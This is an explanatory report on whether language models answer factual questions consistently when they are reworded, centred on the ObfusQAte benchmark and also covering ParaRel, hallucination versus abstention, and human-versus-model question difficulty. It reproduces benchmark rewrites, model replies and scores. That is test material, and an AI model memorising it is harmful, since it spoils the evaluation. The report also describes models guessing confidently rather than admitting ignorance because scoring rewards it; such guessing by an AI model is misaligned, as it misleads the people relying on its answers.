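# Factual question answering under rewording: ObfusQAte and other tests of whether language models give stable answers

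## What it means to ask the same factual question in different words

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many factual questions from what they learned in training. Researchers usually measure this ability by asking a model a list of questions, each worded in only one way, and counting the correct answers. Some researchers then reword the questions, keep the expected answers the same, and count again. The second count is often lower, and the difference is hard to interpret.

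One question appears below in four versions. The last three come from *ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for disguising trivia questions.

- "Who invented the telephone?"
- A request to name the "ingenious person who gifted us with the ability to converse audibly" over long distances.
- The same request, plus the year 1876 and a mention of Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla as competitors.
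- The same request and year, plus some background on the electrical innovations of the period, Edison's among them, and a suggestion that the invention may have happened in Europe.

The expected answer is Alexander Graham Bell every time. If a model answers "Bell" to the plain question and "Edison" to the version that mentions Edison and Tesla, a test that uses only one version will record a success or a failure depending on which it uses. Neither result settles whether the model knows who invented the telephone. The model may succeed because the wording is familiar, since the plain question and Bell's name must appear together on many web pages. It may fail because the other version mentions Edison and Tesla. A score of 70% on a thousand questions, each asked in only one wording, combines a thousand such results and doesn't separate knowledge from luck with the wording.

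Call the plain version the base question, and any altered version a rewrite.

### Answering from memory, guessing and declining

Most of these tests are "closed-book", a term that Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* for question answering in which the model gets only the question. Most earlier systems received a passage containing the answer or could search for one. Roberts and colleagues gave Google's T5 model no such help, so a correct answer had to come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their best version scored 61.6% on TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz-league websites. TriviaQA also supplied most of the base questions for ObfusQAte.

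Chatbots can now search the web, but researchers still give models closed-book tests, partly because a model with poor background knowledge also searches badly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 specialist questions without giving them context or tools. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the current version of that test, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

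A model that lacks a fact can do two things. It can hallucinate, meaning that it gives a false answer as if it were true, or it can abstain, for instance by replying that it does not know. Accuracy treats the two alike. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
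| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many false answers. Jackson and colleagues grade responses as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and define the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect responses divided by the number that were not fully correct. By this definition, the rate is 33% (26/78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% (75/76) for o4-mini. OpenAI uses the same term for the share of all questions answered incorrectly, which is 26% and 75%, so hallucination rates from different sources are not always comparable.

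When accuracy falls on a reworded question, the model may have replaced correct answers with false ones or with admissions of ignorance, and these have very different consequences for a person relying on it. Declining to answer a baffling question is arguably good behaviour. Guessing also inflates a model's accuracy on the original wording, because some guesses will be right, and there is little reason to expect a lucky guess to survive a change of wording. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a model does best by always guessing if an abstention earns no more than an error, and that most popular benchmarks score this way.

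The same wording can also produce different answers. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times in identical words, requesting an answer only if the model knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If they had used three different wordings once each, they might well have attributed the different answers to the wording.

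Researchers commonly control for chance in sampling in one of two ways. They ask each wording many times and compare how often each answer comes up, or they use deterministic decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses deterministic decoding so that any change in the answer must come from the change in the question. However, this method shows only the top answer. If a model gives "Bell" a probability of 51% and "Edison" 49%, a trivial edit can reverse their order, and the result looks the same as a swing from near-certainty in Bell to near-certainty in Edison.

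### Three meanings of "paraphrase"

Writers on this subject use "paraphrase" for at least three operations, and much of the disagreement over results comes from running them together.

*Rewording with the same content* changes the wording of the base question without adding or removing information, as in "Who was the inventor of the telephone?" Only this kind of rewording is strictly a paraphrase, and the rest of this report uses the word in that sense.

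One way to reword a question is to replace a name with a description. For example, "telephone" might become "the ability to converse over long distances." The model then has to work out which invention is meant before it can identify the inventor. The description fits both the telephone and two-way radio, so the model has to choose the more likely one.

The year 1876, the rival inventors and the remark about Europe are all material added to the original question. Added material does not always make a question harder. The year is a clue, because Bell received his patent then, while Edison and Tesla are decoys. When a rewrite contains both a clue and decoys, its score shows only their net effect.

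In the strict sense, two questions ask the same thing if they are semantically equivalent, meaning that each entails the other and they have the same correct answer. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Questions are not true or false, so entailment between them is defined by their answers. One question entails another if any complete answer to the first also answers the second.

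The condition about the answer is logically redundant, because two questions that entail each other must have the same answer. In practice, the program that judges entailment makes mistakes, and a separate check catches some of them. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if a classifier trained to recognise entailment approved it in both directions and a language model, acting as judge, also accepted it as a replacement for the original. The judge was instructed to consider, among other things, whether the two questions could "be both answered the same way". Five human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

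Two questions can have the same answer without being rewordings of each other. "Who was the second president of the National Geographic Society?" has the same answer as the telephone question, Alexander Graham Bell, but it asks about a different fact, and a model could know either fact without the other.

"Who was the inventor of the telephone?" easily meets this standard. The description of long-distance conversation has the right answer, but the entailment holds only for a reader who takes the extra step of connecting the description to the telephone. The version with Edison, Tesla and 1876 entails the base question, but the base question doesn't entail it, because it presupposes a date and a set of competitors that are not in the base question. Ghosh and colleagues describe their rewrites as semantically faithful, meaning that the underlying fact and the expected answer stay the same.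 This is a reasonable requirement for a rewrite, but a looser one than equivalence.

### Average, strict and any-wording accuracy

When each question has several wordings, accuracy can be measured in more than one way. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all wordings of all questions. If some questions have more wordings than others, researchers usually calculate the share for each question first and then average those shares. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every tested wording, and any-wording accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in at least one.

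Here is a small invented example, with four questions in four wordings each.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 of 4 |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 4 |

The model gives 8 correct answers out of 16, so its average accuracy is 50%. It answers only question A correctly in every wording, so its strict accuracy is 25%. It answers each of questions A, B and C correctly in at least one wording, so its any-wording accuracy is 75%.

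Accuracy in each column is also 50%. A researcher who ran the whole test in wording 1 and again in wording 3 would get the same score twice and might conclude that wording makes no difference, even though the answers to half the questions had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A second model might get A and B right in all four wordings and C and D wrong in all four. It would also score 50% in every column, but its strict and any-wording accuracy would both be 50%, so only the spread between the measures distinguishes the two models.

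Any-wording accuracy can overstate what a model knows, because the model may have guessed correctly on one of the wordings. Faghih and colleagues call any-wording accuracy maximum capability and strict accuracy reliable capability. They argue that a model writing a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right by chance, since someone guessing the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from. That is true of blind guesses, but models seldom guess blindly. A model that has narrowed the inventor of the telephone to Bell, Edison or Tesla has a fair chance of being right on each attempt.

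Both measures also depend on how many wordings the researcher tries. Suppose a model that only guesses has a one-in-ten chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others. Over nine wordings, its any-wording accuracy would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Under the same assumption of independence, a model that is right nine times in ten on each wording would have a strict accuracy of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Real answers to different wordings are not independent, so the true effects are smaller. Still, adding wordings can only raise any-wording accuracy and lower strict accuracy, so either figure should be compared between studies only if they use a similar number of wordings.

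### An early test: ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) made one of the first systematic attempts to measure whether language models give the same answer when a question is reworded. Their benchmark, ParaRel, consists of sentences with a gap. A model that completes "Homeland premiered on ..." with the name of a television network should give the same network for "Homeland originally aired on ...". ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer. For their main measurement, Elazar and colleagues used the 31 relations that allow only one correct completion.

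The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in missing words and do not hold conversations. Because these models often produce words that are not names, Elazar and colleagues limited them to a list of possible answers for each relation. They defined consistency as the share of pairs of patterns for which a model gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct.

BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. Its accuracy was 48.1% on the standard pattern for each relation, its strict accuracy was 29.5%, and its any-wording accuracy was 65.7%. Consistency varied widely by relation, from 92% on capital cities to 44% on ownership. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completed "is native to" with Madagascar and a third pattern with Luxembourg.

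BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right in at least one pattern (65.2%) than on facts that it never got right (48.1%). Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the instability, but not all of it, since about a third of the pairs disagreed even for facts that the model got right at least once.

Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge. A trivial program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT to give matching answers and left out the usual gap-filling practice, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, as the model learned to give matching answers that were often wrong.

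Two features of ParaRel make its results less reliable than they look. Models choose answers from a list, which makes guessing easier and inflates any-wording accuracy in particular. The patterns are also deliberately loose paraphrases, which Elazar and colleagues call quasi-paraphrases. For example, being "native to" a place is not quite the same as being born there. Still, human annotators accepted 95.5% of a sample of the pairs as paraphrases, so loose wording may explain some of the inconsistency but can hardly explain most of it.

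Far more capable models have long since replaced BERT and its relatives, so the 2021 percentages don't show how current models perform. Researchers still use the 2021 design, however. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) presented a cleaned-up version of ParaRel, and Faghih and colleagues apply essentially the same strict and any-wording measures to chat models as were used in 2021.

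### Two readings of a drop

If a model scores well on base questions and badly on rewrites of them, one possible explanation is that it has stored the facts but can retrieve them only under some phrasings. For example, its parameters may link the telephone to Bell, but only some wordings of the question activate that link. The high score on base questions would then overstate what the model can reliably produce. Faghih and colleagues favour this explanation for the paraphrases they tested, describing the knowledge as present but inconsistently retrieved.

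Another explanation is that the rewrite is a harder question, or a different one. The model may lack the fact that links the description to the name, or the rewrite may have changed the meaning enough to make another answer defensible. A person who knows that Bell invented the telephone might struggle with the fourth version above, but that wouldn't suggest they were unsure about Bell.

Ghosh and colleagues compare their method to a job interview in which the panel tests a candidate with "intricately nuanced and yet equivalent variants" of a question the candidate may have memorised. This comparison assumes that the variants test the same knowledge. But the researchers instructed the model that wrote the description-only rewrites to produce questions that were "significantly more challenging" and needed more reasoning or outside knowledge. If a rewrite needs outside knowledge that the base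 question did not, a wrong answer may reflect only the lack of that knowledge.

The two readings predict different results. If a model's ability to recall a fact depends on wording, strict paraphrases should cause failures too, and they should sometimes get a correct answer where the base question did not, since nothing makes the original wording special. If the model fails because the rewritten question is harder, failures should be rare for strict paraphrases and increase with each added description or decoy, and people should also find the rewrites harder. It would also help to check, without asking a question, whether the model has the fact at all, for example by testing whether it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it was trained on, as the WikiProfile benchmark does.

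## ObfusQAte: how the three kinds of rewrite are made and what models scored

Ghosh and colleagues released the ObfusQAte method and ObfusQA, a dataset they made with it, in August 2025. They presented both in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. ObfusQA has 1,024 questions, made up of 256 base questions and three rewrites of each.

### From a trivia question to three rewrites

Most of the 256 base questions come from TriviaQA, and a few come from GKToday, an Indian website for people preparing for competitive exams. The questions are short, and many are easy, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Who wrote the novel Gentlemen Prefer Blondes?" Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model rewrote the questions, following different instructions for each of three tiers of rewrite.

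In the first tier, named-entity indirection (NEI), Gemini had to refer indirectly to the people, places, organisations and dates in the question, using a synonym, a pronoun, a description or a family relation. The telephone rewrite about conversing over long distances belongs to this tier, although a telephone is not strictly a named entity.

Distractor indirection (DI) uses the same substitutions and adds a short phrase or clause of context, which must not give away the answer, and a distractor, which can be a related concept or a plausible wrong answer. The researchers' example for Gemini was a question asking whether Marlowe, Shakespeare or Jonson wrote Hamlet. The telephone rewrite that mentions 1876, Edison and Tesla is also a DI question.

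For contextual overload (CO), Gemini again replaced the names, then added irrelevant details, a period or a place, and "red herring facts", which the instructions define as incorrect facts that might seem plausible. The hint about Europe in the longest telephone rewrite is an example of a red herring.

Base questions average 11.6 tokens, NEI rewrites 41.9, DI rewrites 62.3 and CO rewrites 116.1, so the average CO rewrite is ten times as long as the average base question.

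Gemini wrote the NEI and DI rewrites separately, so a DI rewrite is not simply the NEI rewrite with a distractor added. For the capital of Australia, the NEI version describes the country as a Commonwealth realm that greeted the new millennium with "a quadrennial celebration of athletic prowess", meaning the Sydney Olympics of 2000. The DI version calls it "the land Down Under", which is far easier to decode, and adds Melbourne and Sydney as rival cities, described rather than named. The difference between a model's NEI and DI scores therefore reflects both the distractors and how hard the descriptions are to decode.

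The wording of the rewrites also depended partly on chance, because Ghosh and colleagues ran Gemini at a temperature of 0.75. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and picks the next token using these new probabilities. At 0.75, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.5 times as likely. This still leaves a lot of room for variation, and ObfusQA contains only one rewrite per tier for each question. A second run of the same instructions would have produced a different set of rewrites, some easier and some harder.

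Seven undergraduates from an AI research lab then reviewed the rewrites. They checked that each one still pointed to the right entity, asked for the same information and contained no invented errors, and they edited the wording where Gemini had drifted from the original question. Checking for errors must have been difficult in the CO tier, where the reviewers had to remove false facts but keep the ones Gemini had been told to add.

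To measure how well the reviewers agreed, Ghosh and colleagues compared two annotators' verdicts over the whole dataset and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.862. If both annotators accepted half of the rewrites, pₑ would be 0.5 and they would have agreed 93% of the time. If both accepted 90%, pₑ would be 0.82 and they would have agreed about 97.5% of the time. Agreement is high in either case, but the annotators were comparing each rewrite with its base question. A person can agree that a rewrite matches "What is the capital of Australia?" without being able to work out the answer from the rewrite alone, and the researchers report no human scores.

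### What the models scored

Ghosh and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had also written the rewrites. All came out between May 2024 and February 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Nobody seems to have published ObfusQA results for newer models. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute, a benchmark of disguised logic problems on which the average loss was 47% for GPT-4o and 27% for the later GPT-5. Current models might likewise lose less than the 2024 models did on trivia questions, but that is a guess from a different task.

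Each model answered under three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the question without examples, a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt includes instructions to work through the question step by step. The researchers scored answers by exact match (EM). They standardized capitalization, punctuation and spacing, then counted an answer as correct only if it was identical to a listed correct answer. Under this rule, a model can fail for adding a few words to a correct name.

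The table shows the scores of three of the seven models, in percent. The last column gives the relative loss, which is the fall from the base score to the mean of the three rewrite scores, as a share of the base score.

| Model | Prompt | Base | NEI | DI | CO | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Zero-shot | 75.69 | 43.14 | 29.80 | 32.55 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Few-shot | 77.34 | 40.23 | 30.08 | 32.81 | 56% |
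| Llama 3.3 70B | Chain-of-thought | 74.61 | 41.41 | 30.08 | 35.55 | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | Zero-shot | 57.81 | 31.64 | 23.05 | 23.44 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | Few-shot | 57.42 | 32.42 | 24.22 | 26.95 | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chain-of-thought | 61.72 | 36.72 | 26.17 | 30.08 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Zero-shot | 72.27 | 44.92 | 32.03 | 36.72 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Few-shot | 76.95 | 48.44 | 36.72 | 37.50 | 47% |
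| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chain-of-thought | 78.91 | 50.78 | 33.59 | 35.55 | 49% |

All three models lose about half their accuracy, whatever the prompt, and so does GPT-4o. Ghosh and colleagues put GPT-4o's mean drop at 56%, but its scores in their tables give about 50%.

Of the 36 scores in the table, 32 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 256. For example, 78.91% is 202 out of 256, and it could not come from answering 100 questions once each, which would give only whole percentages. Llama's four zero-shot scores fit 255 instead (75.69% is 193 out of 255), presumably because one question dropped out of that run. If a model's true accuracy on questions of some kind is p, its score on a random sample of n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50% accuracy, that is about 3 percentage points for 256 questions and 5 for 100.

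Losses of 25 to 45 points are far too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could explain most of the differences between prompts. The standard error covers only variation from the choice of questions, and running Gemini again on the same base questions would have added further variation.

### Why chain-of-thought made so little difference

Ghosh and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting beats few-shot prompting by 8 to 12%, but their tables show an average advantage of less than 3 percentage points. For the three models above, the average is 1.2 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 3.1 points (Gemini on DI rewrites) to a gain of 4.3 points (GPT-4o mini on base questions and on NEI rewrites).

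Relative gains do not clearly support the claim either, although they are larger than gains in points when scores are low. GPT-4o mini's mean score on the rewrites rose from 27.9% to 31.0%, a relative gain of 11%. But Llama's relative gain was 4%, and Gemini's score fell by 2% in relative terms.

The prompt's wording makes it a weak test of whether reasoning helps with disguised questions. It described the question as obfuscated and included instructions to strip away irrelevant details and red herrings and reverse any transformations. The last instruction, however, was to output only the final answer, "without showing any internal reasoning or extra text". Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash don't generate separate thinking text before they reply, so they can reason step by step only by writing the steps into the reply. A model that followed the last instruction therefore skipped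 the reasoning that the rest of the prompt called for. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini do think before they reply, but they also do so under the other prompts, so this one could add little.

So the small gains are weak evidence about reasoning, but somewhat better evidence about whether warnings help. These models were explicitly told that the question contained misleading material, and their accuracy on the rewrites barely improved.

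The few-shot prompt has a similar weakness. In its introduction, the researchers told the model to study examples containing both a base question and its rewrites, and to infer from them what the new question meant. The template has slots for two base questions and their answers in each tier, but none for a rewrite. If the researchers filled it in as printed, models could learn from the examples how brief an answer should be, but not how to interpret a rewritten question.

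### The longest rewrites are not the hardest

All seven models scored lower on DI than on CO rewrites under the zero-shot prompt, although CO rewrites are nearly twice as long. In the table above, the same is true under the other two prompts. The gap is often small. Under the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o mini answered 59 DI questions correctly and 60 CO questions. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same rewrites, and a batch of DI rewrites that happened to be unusually hard would have lowered all their DI scores. I would not conclude that short distractors are generally harder than long digressions.

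Still, the extra 54 tokens in an average CO rewrite did not lower scores further, as they should have if length alone caused the losses.

Part of the explanation may be that the extra text contains extra clues. The CO rewrite of the Canberra question is full of distractions, including the Great Emu War and the disputed origins of the pavlova, but it also places the city in the Australian Capital Territory and mentions that the Governor-General has a seat there. It names Sydney and Melbourne, then tells the reader to "disregard the spurious claims" that either is the capital. The DI rewrite includes the same two decoys without dismissing them, and it gives fewer hints.

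Most of the drop in accuracy comes with the NEI rewrites, which remove the names. Averaged over the three models in the table, zero-shot accuracy is 68.6% on base questions, 39.9% on NEI rewrites, 28.3% on DI rewrites and 30.9% on CO rewrites. The NEI rewrites account for 29 of the 40 points lost between the base questions and the DI rewrites.

A model could lose that much even if its recall of the answers were perfectly stable, because it also has to decode the descriptions. To get from the NEI rewrite to Canberra, a model has to recognise the Olympics in the phrase about athletic prowess, recall that Australia hosted them in 2000, and then name the capital. Suppose a model decodes a fraction d of the descriptions correctly, always fails on the rest, and otherwise does exactly as well as on the base questions. Its NEI score is then d times its base score. Llama's zero-shot scores fit a d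 of 57%, GPT-4o mini's fit 55% and Gemini's fit 62%, so a model with stable recall that decoded only about three descriptions in five would produce much the same scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.91% on the base questions under the zero-shot prompt, higher than any of the three models in the table. But it scored only 36.72% on the NEI rewrites, lower than Llama and 8 points lower than Gemini. Gemini may have had an advantage in decoding descriptions it had written itself, or Claude may have phrased correct answers in ways that exact match rejects.

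### How many answers changed

Ghosh and colleagues report averages for each tier, but an average doesn't show which questions a model got right. Claude's zero-shot scores correspond to 202 correct answers out of 256 on the base questions and 94 of the 256 on the NEI rewrites. At least 108 questions, the difference between the two totals, must have gone from right to wrong. The number would be higher if other questions went from wrong to right, but it cannot exceed 162, the number of NEI rewrites Claude got wrong.

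More generally, if b is the share of correct answers on the base questions and r is the share on the rewrites, the share that went from right to wrong is at least b − r (when b is the larger) and at most the smaller of b and 1 − r. For Claude, this gives a range from 42.2% to 63.3%. The two extremes look like this, in numbers of questions:

| Base question | NEI rewrite | Fewest changes | Most changes |
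| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 94 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 108 | 162 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 54 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 54 | 0 |

The fewest answers change if rewriting a question never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The most change if Claude correctly answers the rewrite of every question it missed in plain wording, which is hard to believe. A more realistic upper limit assumes that success on a base question has no bearing on success on its rewrite. About 50% of questions would then go from right to wrong (0.789 × 0.633) and about 8% from wrong to right. Knowing the fact presumably helps with both wordings, so probably between 42% and 50% of questions go from right to wrong, and between zero and 8% go from wrong to right.

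The gains would suggest that recall depends on wording, rather than that the questions are harder. But a gain from a DI or CO rewrite would be ambiguous, because those tiers add clues as well as decoys.

Tier averages are even less informative about strict accuracy. Gemini's zero-shot accuracy averages 46.5% over the four versions, but its strict accuracy could be as low as zero and can be no higher than its DI score of 32.0%. Similarly, GPT-4o mini's 59 correct DI answers and 60 correct CO answers could be to nearly the same questions or to entirely different ones.

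Some of the printed examples show how irregular the answers can be. These are four models' replies to the question about who wrote *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*, where the correct answer is Anita Loos:

| Model | Base | NEI | DI | CO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anita Loos | Lauren Weisberger | Anita Loos | Edith Wharton |
| DeepSeek R1 | Anita Loos | Dodie Smith | Anita Loos | Lorelei Lee |
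| o3-mini | Anita Loos | Gregory Maguire | Edith Wharton | Anita Loos |
| GPT-4o | Anita Loos | Anita Loos | Edith Wharton | Evelyn Waugh |

All four models answered the base question and exactly one rewrite correctly, and each rewrite was answered correctly by at least one model. None of them declined to answer. Their wrong answers were the names of other writers, except that DeepSeek R1 once named the novel's heroine. The errors are partly due to the rewrites, since the DI and CO versions mention Loos as if she were someone other than the author.

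Models can still answer questions about famous facts after all three kinds of rewrite. GPT-4o identified the Pacific Ocean, Vatican City and the Moon in every version, including a CO rewrite of the Vatican question of about a hundred words. Ghosh and colleagues mostly chose these examples because the models had answered correctly, so the examples don't show how common such successes are, but they do show that GPT-4o's strict accuracy is above zero.

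## Whether the rewrites ask the same question and the answers were scored fairly

A wrong answer to a rewrite counts against a model's recall only if the listed answer is still the right one and the scoring would have accepted it. Some examples in Ghosh and colleagues' paper fail one of these conditions.

### The printed rewrites

Apart from the telephone question, the paper shows eleven base questions with all three of their rewrites. Most of these 33 rewrites are long-winded but sound. The ones for photosynthesis still lead to photosynthesis, and the ones for the Sistine Chapel lead to Michelangelo despite some garbled grammar. Nine have worse problems:

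| Listed answer | Tier | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | CO | Places the country's highest court outside the city, but the High Court of Australia is in Canberra |
| Jupiter | NEI | Replaces "planet" with "celestial body", which fits the Sun better, and asks how a diameter compares with the Earth's circumference |
| Anita Loos | NEI | Relates the author, through a granddaughter, to the creator of books about a young wizard |
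| Anita Loos | CO | Names Loos as a contemporary of the author |
| Walter (Bruce Willis's real first name) | NEI | Drops the word "real", so "Bruce" is a fair answer |
| United States (Emilio Estevez's birthplace) | CO | Contains no question |
| Vatican City | CO | Describes a state smaller than the gardens of a "pontifical enclave" |
| Ag (the symbol for silver) | DI and CO | Both ask for the largest ocean |

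The Jupiter rewrite starts as a request to identify something and becomes a comparison halfway through. A model could reasonably reply that Jupiter's diameter is about 3.6 times the Earth's circumference, and exact-match scoring would count that reply as wrong.

The CO rewrite about *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes* describes the person it asks for as a contemporary of Loos, so a reader who trusts it has to name someone else. Three of the four models did, and were marked wrong. The NEI rewrite mentions a young wizard, which points to J. K. Rowling, and a family tie to Loos. Ghosh and colleagues give no source for a family tie between Rowling and Loos, and Gemini seems to have made it up. If so, nobody fits the whole description.

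The Vatican rewrite refers to an "aforementioned" enclave, but it doesn't mention one earlier. If the enclave is Vatican City, as seems likely, the expected answer is impossible, because Vatican City would have to be smaller than its own gardens. GPT-4o answered "Vatican City" anyway. The problem with the silver rewrites may be only a printing error. The table lists "Ag" as Claude's reply to a question about oceans, which is hard to believe, so somebody probably pasted the wrong questions into the paper.

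Four more rewrites keep the listed answer but add a second question. The DI rewrite for Canberra first asks whether the capital has more people than Melbourne or rivals Sydney in size. It then asks for the name of "this city", which could grammatically mean Sydney. The DI rewrite for Jupiter asks whether the planet is larger than Neptune or Uranus, and the CO rewrite for Jupiter asks whether it is mostly solid rock. The CO rewrite for Willis ends as a multiple-choice question with Arnold, Walter and Bruno as the options.

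Some flaws make a rewrite easier to answer. The DI rewrite for the Pacific names the other four oceans, so a reader can get the answer by elimination. The NEI rewrite for Willis contains the name "Walter". The Estevez rewrite that contains no question still mentions Hollywood.

Nine out of 33 is 27%, but this figure can't be extended to the whole of ObfusQA, because Ghosh and colleagues picked some of these examples to show models failing and others to show them succeeding. The paper prints four models' replies to the rewrites for Loos, Willis and Estevez. The models gave the listed answer in 9 of 16 replies to the four rewrites that appear in the table above, and in 9 of 20 replies to the other five, so the flawed rewrites did not produce a higher error rate. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole drop in accuracy to bad questions.

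### Why the reviewers did not catch everything

Many of these problems follow from Gemini's instructions. For the DI tier, one example of a distractor was "Was Hamlet published the same year as Romeo and Juliet?" This is a yes-or-no question about dates, so it can't have the same answer as a base question about who wrote Hamlet. The extra questions about population and size look like imitations of this example. For the CO tier, Gemini had to choose a period or place "requiring a more specific answer", which conflicts with keeping the answer the same.

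The human reviewers, by contrast, had to make sure each rewrite had only one valid answer. The deliberate red herrings in the CO tier made that hard to judge. For example, a reader who treats the clause about Australia's highest court as a condition, rather than as background to ignore, has to rule out Canberra.

The reviewers' high kappa doesn't show that the rewrites ask the same question, because kappa measures whether the reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Suppose that 20 rewrites in a batch of 100 are faulty. One reviewer rejects five of the faulty ones, and the other rejects the same five plus one more. They agree on 99 rewrites. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or about 0.90, so kappa is also about 0.90, even though both reviewers accepted 14 faulty rewrites.

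Reviewers are likely to share oversights of this kind when they have the same training and can see the base question, because they know what the rewrite is supposed to mean and can easily miss a clause that contradicts it. A better test would show reviewers only the rewrite, let them use a search engine, and ask for every answer they could defend. The rewrite would pass if they gave only the listed answer.

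### What human answers add

Ghosh and colleagues don't report human accuracy, so their results can't show whether the rewrites are harder for models than for people. Researchers who work with quiz players have developed ways to test this.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, define a question as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely to get it right than skilled models are. They estimate those chances with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that a person or model with skill β correctly answers a question with difficulty θ is

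p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

When skill equals difficulty, the probability p of a correct answer is 50%. The discriminability γ sets how steeply p rises with skill. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. People may get this question wrong about as often as a difficult one, so a plain success rate would not separate ambiguous questions from difficult ones. But skill doesn't help much with an ambiguous question, so its γ is near zero and p stays near 50% for everyone.

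Their measure, AdvScore, starts with the margin μ, which is the skilled humans' probability of success minus the skilled models'. It then lowers the score if experts differ in their chances of answering correctly (δ) and raises it if the question is informative about skill (written here as I):

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + I)

Sung and colleagues calculated it for four sets of questions, using 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models.

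| Question set | Margin μ | Expert disagreement δ | Informativeness I | AdvScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvQA, their own set | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, quiz questions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims to check | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step questions | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle is the most similar of the four to ObfusQA. To answer a question such as "Who directed the highest grossing film?", the reader must identify the film before naming the director, much as the reader of an NEI rewrite must decode a description. Bamboogle was designed to be hard for models, but they did better on it than people did. Models might also do better than people on ObfusQA, in which case the drop in accuracy would reflect difficult questions rather than a weakness peculiar to language models.

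The formula does little to remove bad questions, since a disagreement of 0.11 lowers the score by only a tenth. Human review did more. Of the 399 questions writers submitted for AdvQA, 182 were left after an expert editor filtered them and players in live tournaments objected to others as ill-posed. Sung and colleagues first had ordinary crowdworkers write the questions, but these were often ambiguous.

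Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) went further in *GRACE* to check that people could answer the questions. Six writers and ten editors produced 243 quiz questions, each with at least five clues that get progressively easier. The writer and two editors reviewed each question, and 17 human teams then played 93 matches against one another and against three models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The models did well on unambiguous clues but were inaccurate and overconfident on abstract descriptions.

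That finding matters for the NEI tier because it suggests that models of that generation had trouble with indirect descriptions even in well-made questions. But some of the human advantage came from how the questions were written. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and had to revise clues until it answered wrongly on all but the last one or two, which selected for clues that fool language models.

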